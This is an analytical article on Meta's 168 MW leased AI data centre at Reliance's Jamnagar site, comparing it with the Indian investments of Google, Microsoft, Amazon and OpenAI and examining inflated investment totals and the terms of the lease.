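Businesses rent cloud computing and software mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Pioneer's *Microsoft launches fourth cloud region in Hyderabad* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that Indian spending on public cloud services will grow by 22.2% a year to reach $45.7 billion by 2030, which implies about $20 billion in 2026. Meta's joint venture with Reliance sells adapted AI models to Indian companies, but Meta has no general cloud business in India and is leasing the Jamnagar data centre for its own use.

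Meta could enter the cloud market later by renting out computers at Jamnagar. Renting out the whole site would bring in an estimated $2.3 billion a year, or 5% of the market IDC expects in 2030. That would worry small GPU rental companies more than it would worry Amazon. Meta would also need an Indian reseller to meet the conditions of the tax holiday, and Reliance would be an obvious choice.

Meta's strength in India is its audience. The country has more Facebook users than any other and uses Meta AI the most, according to ThePrint's *Meta, Reliance team up to build 168 MW AI data centre* (2026). Meta can offer its assistant to WhatsApp users without paying anyone to distribute it, while its rivals have had to give products away. In autumn 2025 Google and Reliance began offering Jio customers 18 months of Google's paid AI plan for free, and OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go,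 its cheapest subscription. The telecoms company Airtel had already given its customers a free year of Perplexity, an AI search service. By February 2026 ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Google is also building computing capacity for the Indian public. When construction began in Visakhapatnam, a Google executive said the site would power Gemini and Google Search for "a billion plus Indians", according to W.Media's *Google breaks ground for US$ 15 billion India AI hub in Vishakhapatnam*. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* that the site should also help Google expand its Indian-language tools.

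The Jamnagar data centre probably won't decide this competition. Having a server nearby hardly improves a chatbot. More computing would let Meta offer its agent, Muse, to more Indians, but new servers in Ohio could do that too. Reliance is also due to finish the site about a year after the earliest free Google subscriptions through Jio end in spring 2027, and by then many Indians will have settled on an assistant.

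### What the largest companies have promised

Google's plan is the easiest to compare with Meta's because Google has announced its location and size. Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub* (2026) describes a $15 billion investment over five years in three campuses at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. AdaniConneX, a data centre company half-owned by the Adani group, and Nxtra, Airtel's data centre arm, will lead construction of the buildings. Google did not specify who will own them. A Google executive said in a speech reported by DW that the hub will start at 1 GW and grow to "multiple gigawatts".

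Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, on top of an earlier $3 billion. The money covers cloud and AI infrastructure, training people in AI skills and running its Indian business. Amazon plans to invest $48 billion across all its Indian businesses by 2030, including just over $21 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure.

OpenAI's arrangement looks most like Meta's. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, taking 100 MW at first and possibly 1 GW later.

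| Company and place | Sum | Capacity | Period | Partner | Control of the site | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Jamnagar | Not disclosed | 168 MW, with an option to expand | Delivery by about mid-2028 | Reliance | Leased | Announced in June |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | 1 GW at first | 2026 to 2030 | AdaniConneX and Nxtra | Partners build, ownership not disclosed | Under construction, first phase due in 2028 |
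| Microsoft, mainly Hyderabad, Pune and Chennai | $17.5 billion plus $3 billion | Not disclosed | 2026 to 2029 for the larger sum | Jio and Adani at some sites | Its own and partners' sites | New Hyderabad region open since August |
| Amazon, Mumbai and Hyderabad | Over $21 billion for AI and cloud | Not disclosed | 2026 to 2030 | None named | Builds many of its own sites | Operating, with another Hyderabad site due in 2028 |
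| OpenAI, India | Not disclosed | 100 MW at first | Not disclosed | Tata | Customer of Tata | Announced in February |

Google broke ground on its Vizag data centre in April 2026. N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, said in November that it would open on 15 August 2028, according to *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026). He may have chosen the date, India's Independence Day, as much for its symbolism as for the construction schedule. Some residents oppose the project because they fear environmental damage, according to *Power, water, jobs* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Google has still kept adding to its plans in the state. *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported in December that they now include assembling AI hardware locally.

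### Why the announced totals can't be added up

ICICI Securities added Google's $15 billion, Microsoft's $17.5 billion and Amazon's $48 billion to reach a total of $80.5 billion. But Amazon's figure includes warehouses and deliveries. Counting only Amazon's AI and cloud plans lowers the total by a third, to about $54 billion, which still includes Microsoft's spending on training and daily operations. Amazon has defined investment broadly before. Its nearly $40 billion of past investment in India included employees' pay, according to AI Spectrum India's *Amazon to invest over $35 billion in India by 2030*.

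Companies also announce overlapping plans. Amazon's cloud business pledged $12.7 billion for Indian cloud infrastructure by 2030 (AWS, 2023). Amazon's newer figure of $21 billion covers 2026 to 2030, so adding the two would probably count some of the same data centres twice. A landlord and its tenant can also both count the same building. Adani may count a building in Visakhapatnam towards its investment target while Google counts its payments for that building towards its $15 billion.

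Forecasts of data centre investment in India differ widely per megawatt because forecasters define investment differently. Crisil expects India to need more than 3 trillion rupees (about $32 billion) for 6 GW of new capacity, or roughly $5 million per megawatt. According to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026), the property company JLL expects $110 billion for 4.4 GW, which works out to $25 million per megawatt. Crisil probably counts buildings and electrical equipment, while JLL's figure is high enough to include many of the servers.

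Google's $15 billion for 1 GW falls between the two. If AI servers cost $30 million per megawatt, as assumed for Jamnagar, filling the gigawatt would cost $30 billion, excluding construction. Google designs its own chips and may pay much less. Otherwise, it will need to spend more than $15 billion or leave part of the site empty in 2030.

At Crisil's figure of about $5.3 million per megawatt, Reliance could build the 168 MW for around $0.9 billion. If it charged Meta the same percentage of construction cost as the Louisiana venture, the rent would be about $50 per kilowatt per month, half the amount assumed earlier. The actual construction cost is probably higher, because AI halls need more power and cooling equipment than ordinary ones. Still, this calculation suggests that the estimate of $202 million a year for Meta's rent is more likely too high than too low.

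Promised data centres also take years to build. Companies invested $13-15 billion in Indian data centres between 2020 and 2024, according to research by Rubix Data Sciences summarised in *Here's how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026). Projects announced or begun since then total nearly $90 billion, about six times as much.

### The claim that $400 billion flowed into Indian AI

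Reports on the Meta lease gave a much larger figure. TNW said Indian AI had attracted more than $400 billion in the previous twelve months, mainly for data centres and their electricity. Female Invest's *Why Big Tech Is Pouring Money Into India's AI Infrastructure* repeated the figure a day later. Neither publication named a source for it, and its origin is unknown.

The figure can't be right as a measure of money spent, because India would have had to receive almost all of the $404 billion that S&P Global estimates technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025. Rubix puts India's share of the world's installed data centre capacity at 3-4%. According to Business Today's *India data centre capacity to jump 30% in 2026* (2026), the property company CBRE counted $56.4 billion of Indian data centre investment in 2025 and $126 billion of commitments in total.

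The government has not claimed $400 billion either. In February 2026 India's technology minister hoped for up to $200 billion of data centre investment over the next few years (Roy, 2026, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*). After an AI summit that month, an official statement predicted over $200 billion for infrastructure, models, hardware and applications together (*Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India*, 2026). Outlook Business gave a higher figure of more than $270 billion from large foreign and Indian companies, but over five to seven years.

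Someone could reach roughly $400 billion by adding up promises from the summit. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years. Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 and predicted that related industries would invest another $150 billion as a result. Startuppedia listed Adani's plans alongside the $50 billion that Microsoft intends to spend across the Global South, which includes many developing countries besides India. These figures total $410 billion. There is no evidence that the claim began this way, but plans and predictions covering about a decade could easily be mistaken for one year of spending.

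### How large 168 MW is in India

In its *Data Centre H1 2026 Update* (2026), the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,789 MW of operating capacity in India in mid-2026. Jamnagar's 168 MW equals 9.4% of that. The share is 10.5% using JLL's lower count of 1.6 GW, and 9.3% using the property adviser Savills' count of 1.8 GW, reported in Indian Infrastructure's *India's data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026). These percentages compare a future site with present capacity, so they overstate the site's eventual share.

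Crisil expects India's data centre capacity to reach 7.5 GW by March 2030, which would reduce the Jamnagar site's share to 2.2%. If capacity grew steadily until then, India would have about 3.7 GW in mid-2028, and the site would account for 4.5% of that when it opened.

But to meet Crisil's forecast, the industry would have to add about 1.5 GW a year, nearly three times its pace in the first half of 2026, when Savills counted 258 MW of new capacity. At that pace, India would have about 2.8 GW in mid-2028, and Jamnagar would account for 6% of it.

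The Jamnagar site looks even larger beside current construction, equalling a third of the 509 MW that Cushman & Wakefield found being built in mid-2026. Another 3,351 MW was planned. The comparison overstates the site's relative size because the count leaves out some of the largest projects. The firm's city figures imply only about 230 MW of future capacity outside India's seven main markets, so the count can't include Google's one-gigawatt project at Visakhapatnam.

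### Reliance as landlord, partner and competitor

Reliance, Meta's landlord, also works closely with Google, one of Meta's rivals. Google bought 7.73% of Jio Platforms for $4.5 billion in 2020, the same year Meta invested in it. Reliance has also agreed to host a Google cloud region at Jamnagar, according to *India's AI infrastructure boom*, an article by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Reliance, L&T Make $13.5 Billion Push Into AI Data Centers* names Google's parent company and Meta as partners of Reliance's AI data centre subsidiary.

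Microsoft was in Jamnagar before Meta, but Meta is the first American technology company there at this scale. Microsoft runs two data centres with Jio, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft launches Hyderabad Cloud Region to boost India's AI, cloud infra* (2026), and Microsoft's list of cloud regions places one in Jamnagar and the other in Nagpur. The two sites had a combined capacity of 7.5 MW when Microsoft and Jio announced their partnership in 2019.

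Reliance itself also sells AI services and computing, and Jio promotes Google's assistant to customers who use Meta's assistant on WhatsApp. These roles could conflict with Reliance's duties as Meta's landlord.

The most practical problem is electricity, because Reliance would have to divide the clean power between Meta, Google and its own servers if the batteries in Kutch ran low one evening. It will face a similar choice over land and substations if several tenants want to expand at once. Meta's option may protect Meta, depending on whether it reserves capacity or only lets Meta request it.

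Reliance will also learn about Meta's business because it will manage the site's utilities and see the power load rise as Meta installs servers and fall when they are idle. An AI company would find it useful to know how quickly a competitor was expanding. The contract can restrict which Reliance employees see that information, but Meta would struggle to check that they kept it to themselves.

Reliance has a strong reason to treat Meta fairly, because it wants to fill a campus many times the size of Meta's site. If it favoured its own servers during a shortage, Google and any future tenant would notice. Overlapping relationships of this kind are also common in the industry. Adani builds for both Google and Microsoft, according to ABI Research, and is a customer of Microsoft's new Hyderabad region. Jio's promotion of Gemini may hurt Meta more than anything that happens at the data centre, but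 it began before the lease and would continue without it.

### Adani, Airtel, Tata and other builders

Reliance called itself a "single-window solutions provider" when it announced the lease. Its advantage is that it can supply land, power, water and fibre from within one group, while a tenant elsewhere would usually need several suppliers.

| Builder | Announced plan | Known technology customers | Main advantage |
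|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | Meta, Google and Microsoft | Land, power, water and fibre from one group |
| Adani | $100 billion for 5 GW by 2035 | Google and Microsoft | Large electricity business |
| Airtel | Part of Google's hub at Visakhapatnam | Google | Fibre and undersea cable landings |
| Tata | 100 MW at first, perhaps 1 GW later | OpenAI | IT services for large companies |
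| AirTrunk | $30 billion for 5 GW by 2030 | Not named | Experience of building for hyperscalers abroad |
| Colt and RMZ | $21 billion for 1.25 GW over ten years | Not named | International operator with an Indian developer |
| L&T | $2.5 billion for at least 300 MW | Not named | Its own construction business |

Adani is Reliance's closest competitor. Prokerala's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026) gives Adani's target as 5 GW by 2035. The group generates and transmits electricity across India and is building a very large solar and wind park in Kutch, where Reliance also plans one. It has no mobile network, but Airtel can supply the fibre and the cable landing station at Visakhapatnam. Adani also has a larger order than Reliance. A director of the group described the Visakhapatnam hub as nearly 1 GW in one location, which is about six times the size of Meta's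 first phase.

None of these companies has proved that it can run an AI site of hundreds of megawatts in India. ABI Research puts Adani's flagship campus in Chennai at just 17 MW, and Reliance is behind schedule on 44 MW of its own. They still compete mostly on their plans and access to power, and whichever opens a large site on time will have an advantage in winning the next customer.

Airtel and Tata are narrower rivals. Airtel's Nxtra raised over $700 million from investors including the private equity firm Carlyle, according to Cushman & Wakefield. That sum is useful for ordinary data centres but small for gigawatt campuses. Tata can sell OpenAI's products through its IT services company, which already works for many of the world's largest businesses, and Reliance has no equivalent abroad. Tata also owns a major power company, but it is listed separately, so coordination may take more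 work than at Reliance.

Foreign investment is giving tenants more choice. AirTrunk, an Australian company that builds data centres for hyperscalers, bought the Indian operator Lumina CloudInfra in the first half of 2026. The British data centre operator Colt and the Indian property developer RMZ plan a campus in Visakhapatnam. If even half of this capacity is built, landlords will have to compete harder for the few customers that can fill it.

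### Bargaining between Meta and Reliance

A large foreign tenant makes it easier for Reliance to borrow money and attract other tenants. Lenders prefer buildings with signed customers, and Crisil found that nearly half of India's upcoming data centre capacity already has long-term contracts. The rent matters less, because even $202 million a year would equal only 2% of Reliance's profit in its last financial year.

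The deal also gave Reliance well-timed publicity. Nine days after announcing it, the group set out plans to sell shares in Jio Platforms to the public (Reliance Industries, *Corporate Announcements*, 2026). Jio isn't building the data centre, so the connection is loose, but investors in any part of the group could take Meta's choice as a sign of confidence.

Reliance may have offered Meta a low rent or generous expansion rights in return for these benefits. First tenants often get better terms because they accept a site with no track record, and Meta could also have leased from Adani or AirTrunk. Reliance will be able to get better terms from later customers only if it delivers the 168 MW on time, so most of the improvement in its position would come in 2028 or later.

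Estimates of vacant data centre space, and so of how much choice tenants have, differ widely. JLL put vacancy at a record low of 2.8% in mid-2026, while Cushman & Wakefield put it at 14.9% for shared data centres, evidently because the two firms count different buildings. Cushman & Wakefield attributes Hyderabad's high vacancy mainly to weak business demand for older data centres, and Chennai's largely to recently opened space. Even if 14.9% of all India's operating capacity were vacant, that would be only 267 MW, scattered across many sites, so Meta had little chance of renting 168 MW in one place without having it built.

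Crisil puts data centre rents in India 30-35% below those in comparable markets because construction costs and power tariffs are lower. These lower rents limit what Reliance can charge, since Meta could choose another Indian builder and still pay less than in much of Asia.

Meta will find it harder to leave once it moves in. Indian data centre contracts now typically last 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12, and Crisil expects the high cost of moving to keep customers in place. It also warned that the industry has little record of renewals, so nobody knows how landlords will behave when the first of these long contracts end. Google spread this risk by choosing two builders at Visakhapatnam, and Amazon avoids some of it by building its own sites.

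Meta may have a second supplier in India. Months before the Reliance deal, Khaleej Times reported that Meta was having a data centre built near Google's in Visakhapatnam. But in June Reliance described Jamnagar as Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India, so the other project may have been space in a shared building or a plan that Meta had not finalised. A working site in Visakhapatnam would give Meta more bargaining power when discussing expansion with Reliance. Without one, Meta would depend on Reliance for capacity in India, but that risk is manageable at 168 MW because Meta can still serve the country from abroad.

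### A new phase of competition or a late arrival

Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, called the lease transformative for India's digital infrastructure. Some evidence suggests it is part of a new phase. Meta will use an Indian site for its worldwide operations, whereas foreign companies have mostly built there to serve Indian customers. The four largest American hyperscalers all now have big projects in the country. Projects are also getting larger. The number of sites above 50 MW rose from 31 in 2025 to 44 by the third quarter of 2026, and projects above 100 MW increased by 80%, according to Business Today's *India’s 100 MW plus data centre projects surge 80%* (2026). IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026) reported that sites above 50 MW made up 55% of planned capacity in the main markets.

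Meta probably did not start this round of data centre investment. Google announced its hub in October 2025, Microsoft and Amazon followed in December, and Adani and Reliance made their huge pledges in February 2026. Meta signed its lease in June. The 168 MW site would have stood out a few years earlier, but by then it was one of many large projects.

Meta may not be late. If every company keeps to schedule, it will open its first large Indian site at about the same time as Google and Amazon, two of its three main rivals, open theirs. Naidu's opening date for Google is about two months after Reliance's deadline at Jamnagar, and Amazon's new Hyderabad site is also due in 2028. Microsoft, the third rival, opened its Hyderabad region almost two years before Reliance is due to finish.

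The gap in size also depends on whether it is measured by power or spending. Jamnagar has a sixth of the first gigawatt that Google plans. But if Meta spent $5 billion on servers there, that would be a third of Google's $15 billion and nearly a quarter of what Amazon plans to spend on AI and cloud. Meta doesn't publish an Indian investment total, so rankings of pledges make it look less committed than it may be.

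On the whole, the lease seems more like a modest entry than a turning point. It gives Indian builders another very large customer to compete for, which none of them could count on a year earlier. It does not give Indian businesses a new cloud provider, and it gives Meta's users little they could not get from servers elsewhere. That could change if Meta uses its option to expand. At 1 GW, Jamnagar would match the first stage of Google's hub and have far more capacity than Meta's own Indian services are likely to use. Meta would then have a strong reason to run work there for other countries or to sell computing in India.
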